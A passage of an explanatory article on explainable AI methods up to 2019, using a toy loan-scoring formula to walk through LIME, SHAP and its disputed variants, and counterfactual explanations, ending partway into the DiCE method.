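# Explainable AI in 2019: methods, open-source tools and how far they showed why a model decided

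## What explaining an algorithm meant in 2019

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to explain why a machine-learning system produced a given output. In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one written by a person. By 2019, banks, hospitals and courts were using such rules in decisions about people, often when nobody could say how a rule had reached a given answer. Researchers had invented many methods for explaining these systems after the fact, and companies were giving away software that ran them. It was much less clear whether the explanations described what the systems had actually computed.

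In 2019, explaining an algorithm meant explaining a trained model. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) describes the usual way to produce one, in which a training algorithm goes through examples of inputs paired with their outputs and adjusts the model to do as well as possible on some measure of performance. For a bank, the inputs might be facts about past borrowers and the output whether each of them repaid. After training, the model is a fixed function that takes facts about an applicant and returns a number or a verdict.

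Suppose a bank's model uses only two facts, or features, about an applicant:

score = 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.6 × missed payments

The bank approves anyone who scores 1 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 thousand and 2 missed payments gets 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the bank refuses the loan. The bank's applicants have an average income of 40 thousand and an average of 0.5 missed payments. A person with those figures would score 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7 and get the loan.

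The formula is invented but plausible. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO trained its credit models with logistic regression, which also adds up weighted features, and gave interpretability as a reason. The formula is useful here because readers can see exactly how it works, so a wrong explanation of it is easy to catch.

### Two kinds of black box

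People call a model a black box when they cannot follow its workings, either because it is too complicated or because it is secret. *Machine Learning Interpretability* (Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso, 2019), a survey of the field, mentions image-recognition networks more than 200 layers deep and says that even experts cannot fully understand the rationale behind complex models' predictions. Its example of a secret model is COMPAS, a widely used program for assessing criminal risk, whose proprietary code made it harder for outsiders to audit it for bias.

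The loan formula is simple enough to work out on paper, but it is a black box to the applicant if the bank will not show it. The owner can end the secrecy, at least in principle, by publishing the formula. Publishing does little about complexity. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021) point out in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* that a complex system may have millions of lines of code and millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and having them available does not make them readable.

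### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

One way to avoid a black box is to use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple or constrained enough that a person can read how it reaches its output. Examples include the loan formula and a short decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions ending in a decision. Kim and Doshi-Velez describe such a model as its own explanation.

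Choosing a simple type of model does not guarantee this, though. Lipton proposes a strict test of whether a person could take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. By that test, a linear formula with thousands of terms or a very deep decision tree can do worse than a compact neural network. He also warns that weights that look readable can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Somebody who reads the −0.6 in the loan formula knows exactly what the model does with a missed payment, but hasn't learned from it how missed payments affect repayment in the world.

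A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that someone runs after training, such as a program that analyses the refused application and outputs "the missed payments took 1.2 points off the score". This approach is attractive because the bank can keep whatever model predicts best, but the explanation may not match what the model computed. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes that computation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The explanation about the missed payments is faithful. "You have not been in your job long enough" is plausible, since a lender might well care about that, but it is false because the formula has no input for employment.

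Lipton feared that developers would optimise explanations for plausibility, deliberately or not. In one system he discusses, one model chooses actions and a second describes the strategy in words. The second model was trained to imitate explanations from human players, which did not guarantee that its own explanations gave the real basis for an action. He adds that people do something similar, since journalists and social scientists have shown that admissions decisions credited to "leadership" often disguise racial or gender discrimination. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew the stronger conclusion in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable in the first place.

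Many post-hoc methods are model-agnostic, meaning they need only a model's inputs and outputs. A consumer group that had never seen the loan formula could submit the same applicant with a higher income and see whether the answer changed. Kim and Doshi-Velez consider this an advantage for outside agencies with limited access. Carvalho and colleagues also recommend explanations as a way to address worries about trade secrets, since a company can explain a decision without revealing its system's internal logic. Faithfulness matters most in such cases, because the person who receives the explanation cannot check it against the model.

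Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation describes a single prediction ("this applicant lost 1.2 points for missed payments"), while a global one describes the model's overall behaviour ("every missed payment lowers the score by 0.6 points"). LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known methods of the period, are mainly local.

Some explanations use a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a more complex one. For example, an analyst who cannot see the loan formula might watch many decisions and conclude that the bank approves people with fewer than two missed payments and refuses everybody else. For incomes from 32 thousand up to just under 44 thousand, this rule is always right. It is wrong about a person on 60 thousand with two missed payments, who scores 1.8 and gets the loan. For the applicant on 30 thousand with two missed payments, the rule correctly predicts a refusal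 but gives a misleading reason. It implies that the bank would have approved the applicant with one missed payment, when in fact the score would have been 0.9 and the bank would still have refused.

### Three people asking about a loan

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced IBM's free explanation toolkit, illustrates this with a bank where three people want the loan decision process explained. The existing process is complicated, partly data-driven and partly based on business rules, and the bank wants to preserve as much of it as possible.

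A loan officer has a recommendation to approve an applicant, Alice, and needs to know whether it is justified. The paper suggests a local explanation made of examples of similar applicants whom the bank also approved. Bob, whose application failed, wants to know why, and above all what he could do to change the decision next time. He also needs a local explanation, but one about the features in his own profile. A bank executive cares little about individual cases and wants some assurance that the model generally bases its recommendations on sensible factors. This requires a global explanation, for which the paper suggests a surrogate model that the executive can read.

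These three requests need different answers. Bob would learn nothing about his own prospects from a folder of approved customers who resemble Alice. The answers also reveal different amounts about the model. The customers who resemble Alice show that the bank has been consistent, which is useful, but a great many different formulas would have approved the same people. The executive's surrogate describes the whole model, so it can be wrong in many more places.

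Arya and colleagues also mention that if past loan officers wrote down their reasons, a model can learn from those notes to give the loan officer a reason for each decision in the officers' own language. This would probably be the most welcome kind of explanation, but it raises Lipton's worry, because a model trained to reproduce officers' reasons may learn what officers find acceptable.

The paper acknowledges that in practice a data scientist would usually choose the method for everyone, so Bob gets the explanation that someone else thought he needed.

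### The field in 2019

Carvalho and colleagues trace interest in explaining algorithms from expert systems, an early kind of AI program, in the 1970s to neural networks and then, in the 2000s, recommendation systems. Interest declined as researchers concentrated on predictive power, and revived when nobody could understand the models that predicted best. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, found more than 20,000 publications on interpretability in machine learning from the preceding five years.

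DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran one of the most prominent efforts. It formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2015, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), and the programme ended in 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a four-year schedule that began in May 2017. Eleven teams built explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. The intended users included intelligence analysts who must decide which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue and operators who send out autonomous vehicles.

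The teams used three broad strategies. Some modified neural networks to learn features people could understand. Some worked on models with a more readable structure. Others treated any model as a black box, experimented on it and used the results to infer an approximate explainable model, or surrogate. Gunning and Aha justified the effort by citing a tension between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. They illustrated it with a graph they called notional, so it should not count as evidence that the tension is as general as they suggest.

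DARPA required an explainable system to explain its rationale, convey its strengths and weaknesses, and give the user an idea of how it would behave in future. To test this, the evaluation plan had people do the same kind of task with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with a conventional system that could not explain itself. The evaluators would measure satisfaction, task performance, trust and the accuracy of the user's mental picture of the system. Satisfaction measures plausibility, so a confident but false explanation could score well on it. The accuracy of the mental picture comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because a user misled by an explanation should do badly at predicting what the system will do next.

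### No agreement on what an explanation is

All this work went on without a shared definition of interpretability. Lipton had observed in 2016 that papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. After reading the literature, he thought the term was ill-defined, rather than that everyone agreed on a definition nobody had written down, and that claims about interpretability therefore had a "quasi-scientific character". He proposed that anyone who claims interpretability should fix a definition and then show that the model or the explanation meets it.

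Doshi-Velez and Kim found that researchers largely relied on a "you'll know it when you see it" notion of interpretability. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, but acknowledged that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", so their own definition depends on an imprecise term. They were more helpful on when people need an explanation. Sorting letters by postal code does not require one, because people have tested the problem thoroughly and trust the result. People need an explanation when the formal statement of a problem leaves something out, because it gives them a chance to notice the omission. For example, a bank can train a model to minimise defaults, but it may also want to lend fairly, and it cannot write down everything it means by fairness as a quantity to optimise.

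Other definitions were also in use, and they did not all mean the same thing. Carvalho and colleagues quote one that defines interpretability as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision, and another that defines it as the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. The analyst with the missed-payments rule illustrates the difference, correctly predicting every decision for applicants earning between 32 and 44 thousand without knowing that income matters.

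Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, thought the field was looking in the wrong place. Most researchers were going by their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, he argued, and experts on a model are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. Philosophers and psychologists had studied the question for decades. From a survey of more than 250 publications he drew four findings:

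- People want contrasts. They ask why one thing happened instead of another, so Bob's question is why the bank refused him instead of approving him.
- People select. They expect one or two causes from a possibly endless list, and biases influence the choice.
- Causes satisfy people better than probabilities do. "Most applicants like you default" is a poor explanation unless something accounts for the pattern.
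- Explanation is social, a transfer of knowledge in which the explainer takes account of what the other person already believes.

If Miller is right, a good everyday explanation deliberately leaves out some causes. This is a problem for anyone who also wants the explanation to be faithful to the model, because the person choosing the causes can pick the ones that suit them.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) argues that most work in the field produces simplified approximations of complex models, which resemble scientific models more than everyday explanations. The paper compares them to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for much day-to-day engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows those limits can use it safely, and an expert can use an approximation of a bank's model in the same way. For a refused applicant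 who isn't told where the approximation stops holding, it is at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading. The missed-payments rule is harmless if it is labelled as applying only to incomes from 32 to 44 thousand, but the field generally avoided working out such limits.

Mittelstadt and colleagues wanted researchers to turn to contrastive, interactive explanations that people could use to contest a decision. They also warned that a company could pick the explanation least likely to provoke a challenge.

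Confusion over terminology continued after 2019. Arya and colleagues had used "explainable" and "interpretable" more or less interchangeably, though they acknowledged that some scholars distinguish them sharply. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) credited Lipton, as well as Doshi-Velez and Kim, with trying to clarify definitions and aims, and focused on how researchers test their claims. A few months later, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) complained that the literature was very difficult to follow, "even for us", and that review papers still failed to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model.

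## Explaining one decision with LIME and SHAP

A feature attribution is one way to explain a refusal to an applicant. It lists how much each input feature contributed to the model's output. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) both calculate these contributions from the model's outputs on altered copies of the input, called perturbations. SHAP's numbers have a mathematical guarantee that LIME's lack, but the guarantee doesn't define what it means for a feature to be absent, and researchers still disagreed about that in 2026.

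### How LIME works

A complicated model may behave quite simply in the neighbourhood of a single input, much as a curved line looks nearly straight from close up. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea to build LIME. It fits a simple surrogate model around one input and makes no attempt to imitate the original model anywhere else. For a model that sorts texts into classes, the procedure runs as follows:

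1. Describe the text in terms a person can follow. The model may convert each word into a long list of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so LIME uses an "interpretable representation", a row of ones and zeros recording which words are present. For a photograph, the ones and zeros stand for patches of similar pixels.
2. Make altered copies by deleting words at random, a few from some copies and most of them from others.
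3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original text.
5. Fit a linear formula with only a few terms to the recorded outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one objective:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, x is the input, and G is the family of simple models that LIME may choose from. The term L measures how badly the surrogate g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For linear surrogates, L is a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies z, where z′ is the row of ones and zeros that describes a copy:

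L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance between the copy and the original, and the kernel width σ controls how quickly a copy's influence falls as that distance grows.

If an "absent" feature in the loan formula takes the average applicant's value, there are only four possible copies of the refused applicant. The formula gives 1.7 with both features absent, 1.2 with only his income present, 0.8 with only his missed payments present, and 0.3 with both present. One linear formula fits all four scores exactly: 1.7, minus 0.5 if his income is present and minus 0.9 if his missed payments are. LIME finds this formula whatever weights the copies have, because the model is itself linear.

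### The settings a LIME user chooses

A linear formula rarely fits a model that needs LIME exactly. Suppose a model with two inputs outputs 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise, and an analyst wants to explain its output at (1,1), with 0 standing for absent. The four copies, (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), give outputs of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and no linear formula fits all four.

If σ is so large that all four copies count equally, the best fit (with a constant term, as SHAP's inventors write LIME's formula) is −0.25 + 0.5 for each input present. If the kernel is narrower, so that each missing input cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, the best fit becomes −0.64 + 0.8 for each input present. As the kernel narrows further, each coefficient approaches 1. This is reasonable in one sense, because removing either input alone removes the entire output. But an analyst could report that an input contributed 0.5,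 0.8 or nearly 1 to the same decision by the same model, depending on σ, a setting the applicant is never told about.

The user also chooses N, the number of altered copies. LIME deletes words at random, so two runs can give different explanations. A larger N reduces the difference but takes longer. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and around 10 minutes for each prediction by Inception, Google's image-recognition network. They left it to future work to determine how many copies are enough.

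The third setting is K, the number of features the explanation may contain. LIME selects K features with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero, and then refits the coefficients of the selected features. A small K suits people who expect one or two causes, as Miller found most people do, but it leaves out other factors. With K set to 1 and equal weights, LIME's explanation of the loan decision would mention only missed payments, and its formula would put the score at 0.55 instead of 0.3.

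LIME cannot explain a decision well, whatever its settings, when its representation cannot express what the model does. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, so a list of important patches cannot explain its decision. LIME may also fail because the model is sharply non-linear even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring how well the linear fit matches the model on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. In the two-input example, the user would learn that the widest-kernel fit predicts 0.75 where the model outputs 1, which is a good reason to distrust the fit.

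### The newsgroup classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues' best demonstration used a well-known collection of posts from internet discussion groups. They trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the posts they had held back for testing, and most people would have been happy to use it.

LIME's explanation of one prediction listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion and came from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Removing the headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

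To find out how much this mattered, the researchers collected 819 web pages about each subject. The classifier scored 57.3% on them, where guessing would score 50%. They then removed many of the misleading words by hand and trained a second version, which scored 69.0% on the web pages but only 88.6% on the original test. Someone choosing between the two by their original test scores would have picked the first, even though it did worse on the web pages.

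They then showed explanations from both classifiers to crowd workers who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts, and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. The workers were good at choosing the right one. LIME helped them most, though they also did well with a cruder method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes. So part of the benefit came simply from seeing some influential words. In another experiment, workers deleted words that looked irrelevant over three rounds, taking just under 11 minutes in total, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. (A similar exercise with photographs of wolves and huskies became more famous.)

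This is strong evidence that LIME can expose a bad model, but the case was favourable to LIME. The fault lay in individual words, which are what the representation describes, and anybody could see that "Host" is no evidence of atheism. By contrast, a loan officer who saw a LIME explanation saying that income and missed payments drove a decision would find it reasonable whether or not it was true.

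### How SHAP divides the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of one form:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁′ + … + φ_M z_M′

Each z′ is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is a starting value, and each φ is one feature's credit. The methods differ only in how they calculate the credits. Lundberg and Lee argued that only one way was right, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had published in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Other researchers had already applied it to individual predictions in 2010.

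Shapley values come from adding the features one at a time and recording how much each one changes the output. In the loan example, the average applicant scores 1.7. Adding the real applicant's income first lowers the score by 0.5, to 1.2, and adding his missed payments then lowers it by 0.9, to 0.3. In the opposite order, the missed payments lower the score by 0.9, to 0.8, and the income lowers it by 0.5, to 0.3. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders, so income gets −0.5 and missed payments get −0.9. Added to the base of 1.7, they give 0.3, the score that led to the refusal.

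In general, with M features and v(S) standing for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is the change from adding i to S.

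SHAP attributes a loss of 0.9 points to the applicant's missed payments, but a figure of 1.2 could also be perfectly faithful. Both are correct, but they use different baselines. The 0.9 compares him with the average applicant, who has missed half a payment, while the 1.2 compares him with somebody who has never missed one. He needs to know which comparison the bank has made.

Lundberg and Lee justified Shapley values with three properties:

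- Local accuracy: the starting value and the credits add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input being explained gets no credit.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same, whatever other features are present, the feature's credit does not fall.

Under their theorem, only one explanation of this additive form has all three properties, and its credits are the Shapley values. LIME with its usual settings must therefore sometimes break local accuracy or consistency, as it does for the model that needs both inputs to be 1. Each input to that model has a Shapley value of 0.5, because whichever input comes second gets all the credit and each comes second in half the orders. LIME gave the same credits with equal weights but reached 0.75, whereas SHAP reaches the correct output of 1 because it starts from 0.

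The theorem has a gap, though. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows that a different method, which always adds the features in one fixed order, also satisfies the three properties. In the two-input model, this method gives the second input all the credit and the first input none. Excluding it requires a fourth property, symmetry, which means that interchangeable features get equal credit. Lundberg and Lee had claimed that symmetry was redundant, but it was among Shapley's original conditions, so the repair is simple. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) still states the theorem with three properties.

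Lundberg and Lee also checked their method against people's judgement. They described a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has a fever or a cough but not both, 2 if the patient has both and 0 if the patient has neither, and asked 30 people to divide a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Each symptom adds 5 if it is counted first and subtracts 3 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. People's answers agreed with SHAP much better than with the alternatives. This suggests that people find the division fair, which supports the plausibility of SHAP's explanations.

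Faithfulness is harder to establish, even when the SHAP values are computed exactly. The two-input model and a model that averages its inputs both output 1 at (1,1), and SHAP credits each input with 0.5 in both cases. But if one input drops to 0, the first model's output falls to 0 and the second's falls only to 0.5. Someone who had only the attribution could not tell which model made the decision.

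LIME and SHAP also compare a prediction with different averages. According to *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019), Shapley values explain how a prediction differs from the average over everybody, while LIME's coefficients explain how it differs from the average over similar cases. The paper's example is a model that predicts whether a driver will crash. SHAP compares a young man with all licensed drivers, while LIME compares him with drivers like himself, so his age could matter a great deal in SHAP's explanation and very little in LIME's.

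### Computing Shapley values

The Shapley formula needs the model's output for every possible set of features. Ten features have 1,024 such sets, and thirty have more than a billion.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, gets around this with LIME's machinery. They proved that a weighted linear fit returns exactly the Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and weights each copy as follows:

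π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ (M choose |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|) ]

|z′| is the number of features present. With four features, a copy with one or three of them present gets a weight of 1/4, and a copy with two gets 1/8. LIME's kernel favours copies that are almost complete, but this one gives equal weight to copies that are almost empty, which show what a feature does more or less on its own. Copies with no features or all of them get infinite weight, so the fit has to match the model exactly at both ends, and that is where local accuracy comes from. When there are too many copies to try, the program takes a sample and the values become estimates. Lundberg and Lee found that this needed fewer runs of the model than an earlier sampling method for similar accuracy.

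Tree SHAP works only on models built from decision trees, and it uses their structure to avoid going through sets of features one by one. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to T × L × D², for T trees with L leaves and a depth of D. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, that is about 80,000 steps, however many features there are. The values are exact in that Tree SHAP does not sample sets of features, but its two versions give different values when features are correlated.

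A third variant, Deep SHAP, speeds up the calculation for neural networks by working out Shapley values for small components and combining them. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the result then depends on how the network arranges the calculation. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, and the baseline is 0 for each. If the network multiplies the first two and then brings in the third, Deep SHAP gives the three inputs credits of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it starts with the second and third, the credits are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Shapley values for the whole function are 1/3 each, because the three inputs play identical roles.

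### What it means for a feature to be absent

Everything so far assumes that a feature can be removed. Most models cannot process an application with the income left blank, so the analyst has to put in a substitute value, and the Shapley formula does not specify which one.

The simplest way to fill in absent features is with a single baseline, such as zero or the average applicant. A second method, called marginal or interventional, draws them at random from the data, regardless of the values of the present features. A third, called conditional, draws them only from cases that match the present features. If the applicant's income is present and his missed payments are absent, the marginal method averages over the missed payments of all applicants, while the conditional method averages over those of applicants with the same income.

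The last two agree when features are independent but can disagree badly when they are not. For example, a model might have two features that always have the same value, such as two records of one fair coin toss, and use only the first. For an input where both features equal 1, the table shows the expected output for each set of known features and the resulting credits.

| Version | Neither known | First known | Second known | Both known | Credit to first | Credit to second |
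|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two versions differ only in the column where the second feature alone is known. In the marginal version, knowing the second feature does not restrict the first, so the average output stays at 0.5. In the conditional version, knowing that the second feature is 1 means that the first must be 1 too, so the output is certain to be 1. The second feature therefore raises the output by 0.5 when it is added first and by nothing when it is added second. This averages to 0.25, which is half the credit, although the feature played no part in the decision.

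Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because it is hard to calculate, they approximated it with the marginal version by assuming that features are independent. Two groups of critics objected to this in 2019, for opposite reasons.

Aas and colleagues accepted the definition but argued that Kernel SHAP can approximate it badly. It assumes that features are independent, which real features rarely are, so it can give very wrong explanations even of a plain linear model. They proposed several ways to estimate conditional Shapley values and tested them on simulated data, where they could calculate the true values. In one experiment with three features and a linear model, ordinary Kernel SHAP worked well when the features were independent, but every alternative beat it once the correlation passed 0.05. They also found that Tree SHAP could be highly inaccurate on correlated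 features. The experiments are persuasive about how to estimate conditional Shapley values, but they can't settle whether people should use those values, because they treated the conditional values as the true ones.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, thought that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right but their definition was wrong. The coin example comes from this paper. They pointed out that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To find out what an input does, an analyst should therefore set it to a value and leave the others alone, as an experimenter would, which gives exactly the marginal version. They concluded that Aas and colleagues' attempt to improve SHAP would make it worse.

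Sundararajan and Najmi argued that so many different calculations were called Shapley values that the uniqueness theorem had become meaningless. They especially criticized the conditional version. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the conditional version gave credit to the seven of ten features that the model ignored. In a fairness audit, an auditor might therefore conclude that a model relies on a protected characteristic it does not use. They also noticed that if none of a person's values occurs elsewhere in the data, a direct calculation of the conditional version gives every feature equal credit, whatever the model does. Averaging over similar people instead of identical ones helps, but nobody knows how similar they should be.

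They preferred a single explicit baseline, and proved a uniqueness theorem for that version under a longer list of conditions. A bank could choose a baseline with the refused applicant's own age, so that the explanation gives no credit to age, which he cannot change. But somebody has to choose the baseline, and that choice can decide the result. For the model that needs both inputs to be 1, Sarpong and Commey show that moving the baseline from (0,0) to (1,0) changes the credits from 0.5 each to 0 and 1.

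### Inputs that could not exist

The strongest argument against the marginal version is that it can create unrealistic inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where mixing one person's details with another's may produce a husband who has never married. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) mentions children under 16 with driving licences. LIME has a similar problem, since deleting words at random leaves texts nobody would write.

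This hardly matters for the loan formula, because it treats income and missed payments in the same way at every value. A more flexible model has learned from data about real people, so there is no reason to expect sensible outputs for impossible combinations such as unmarried husbands. The model does compute those outputs, so an explanation that includes them is faithful in a narrow sense. But part of the applicant's explanation then depends on how the model treats people who could not exist.

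Frye and colleagues used the conditional version for this reason. Their census model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The marginal version showed that the model depended directly on marital status more than on relationship (the feature with values such as "husband"). The conditional version gave equal importance to the two features because they are so closely correlated. The marginal version was more informative for someone who wants to know which of the two the model uses.

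Frye and colleagues also tried giving credit first to features that come earlier in a person's life, and only then to the later features they influence. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value, but it ranked first under this method because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. A regulator worried about discrimination would want to know this, and the marginal version is designed to leave it out. However, the new ranking depends on the people in the data as well as on the model.

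Rozenfeld sides with Janzing and colleagues. He shows that, for two correlated features, the conditional version is equivalent to assuming that the first causes the second, then assuming the reverse, and averaging the results. He calls this treating correlation as causation. His formula implies that in a linear model, a feature the model ignores can get 40% of the credit if it has a correlation of 0.8 with the feature the model uses and both values are equally far above average. He considers impossible inputs a practical problem that better data, or models that extrapolate better, could at least partly fix. He seems to understate the problem for someone who has to explain an existing model, but he is right that the two faults differ in kind. Testing a model on impossible inputs still shows something about the model, while the credit for an ignored feature comes entirely from the data.

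### Where the dispute stood in 2025 and 2026

Rozenfeld notes that Lundberg, Lee and two colleagues had already proposed a compromise in 2020, using the marginal version to be "true to the model" and the conditional version to be "true to the data". In practice, software has moved towards the marginal version. Janzing and colleagues noted in November 2019 that SHAP's tree explainer had changed in line with their view, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of tools such as Tree SHAP use the marginal version by default. The conditional version still has supporters. The same 2026 paper works out confidence intervals for it and describes the wide range of conditional estimators available by 2025 in shapr, the package that Aas and colleagues started.

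Researchers disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (February 2026) calls the conditional one standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (February 2026) emphasises that the most commonly used packages take the marginal approach. A reader therefore can't tell from the label "SHAP values" on a chart whether a feature with a large bar influenced the model at all. Sarpong and Commey recommend publishing the assumptions with the numbers, since every method of this kind makes some.

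The marginal version is better for showing what a model computed, provided that the analyst checks how many of its altered inputs could really occur. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) included a variant that draws every absent feature separately, so the absent features may not fit even with each other. Although this worsens the problem of impossible inputs, the analysts in the study rated this variant clearest.

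## Telling a person what would have changed the decision

SHAP's explanation of the refused loan attributes 0.9 points to the applicant's missed payments and 0.5 to his income, but it doesn't show what would have got the loan approved. A counterfactual explanation does this by describing a changed input that would have given a different output. An example is "If you had earned 44 thousand instead of 30 thousand, the bank would have approved the loan." This is correct because his score would then have been 2.2 − 1.2 = 1, which is just enough for approval.

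Other answers are also correct. With no missed payments, he would have scored 1.5. With one missed payment and an income of 32 thousand, he would have scored 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. The bank could truthfully give any of the three answers in its letter, but each would lead him to do something quite different, so somebody has to choose which one to give.

### Searching for the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted the answer that changes the input as little as possible. Their method reverses training: it holds the model's weights fixed and adjusts the example, looking for the input x′ that solves:

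min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f is the model and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises outputs far from y′, and d penalises inputs far from x. The number λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second, and the program keeps raising it until the output is close enough to y′.

Suppose the search can change only the applicant's income, and every 10 thousand counts as one unit of distance. The best answer for a given λ leaves his score 1/λ short of the target. With λ at 10, the search returns an income of 42 thousand and a score of 0.9. With λ at 100, it returns 43.8 thousand and 0.99. The bank would refuse him at either income, so whoever runs the search has to check that the result would be approved.

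For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggested adding up the changes in all the features after dividing each by how much that feature usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between people's values for a feature and the median value. Dividing a change by the feature's MAD makes it count less if the feature varies a lot from person to person. Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones favours answers that alter only a few features, which are easier to read.

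This breaks down on the bank's own data. Applicants have missed 0.5 payments on average, so at least half of them must have missed none. The median is then 0 and so, barring a freak case, is the MAD, and the formula divides by zero. The bank has to decide for itself how much income one missed payment is worth, and the decision settles which answer is nearest (distances are in thousands of income):

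| One missed payment counts as | Income of 44 | No missed payments | One missed payment, income of 32 | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 14 | 2 | 3 | No missed payments |
| 5 thousand | 14 | 10 | 7 | One missed payment, income of 32 |
| 15 thousand | 14 | 30 | 17 | Income of 44 |

Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for changes to these inputs that would have given each student an average predicted grade. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance produced an impossible grade average of 8.4. The distance weighted by MAD left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

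The first searches also gave students fractional and even negative values for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1, so the researchers had to force the variable to one value or the other. An unrestricted search on the loan formula could likewise produce an impossible recommendation, such as 0.83 missed payments.

Even a well-behaved scale for comparing changes in different features comes from the data, not from the applicant's circumstances. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) imagine two competing lenders. An extra year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in the other's. The lenders could therefore give the same person different advice for no reason that matters to her.

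### Offering several answers

One response is to give people a choice. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for k counterfactuals c₁ … cₖ together by minimising:

average of yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + λ₁ × average of dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × det(K)

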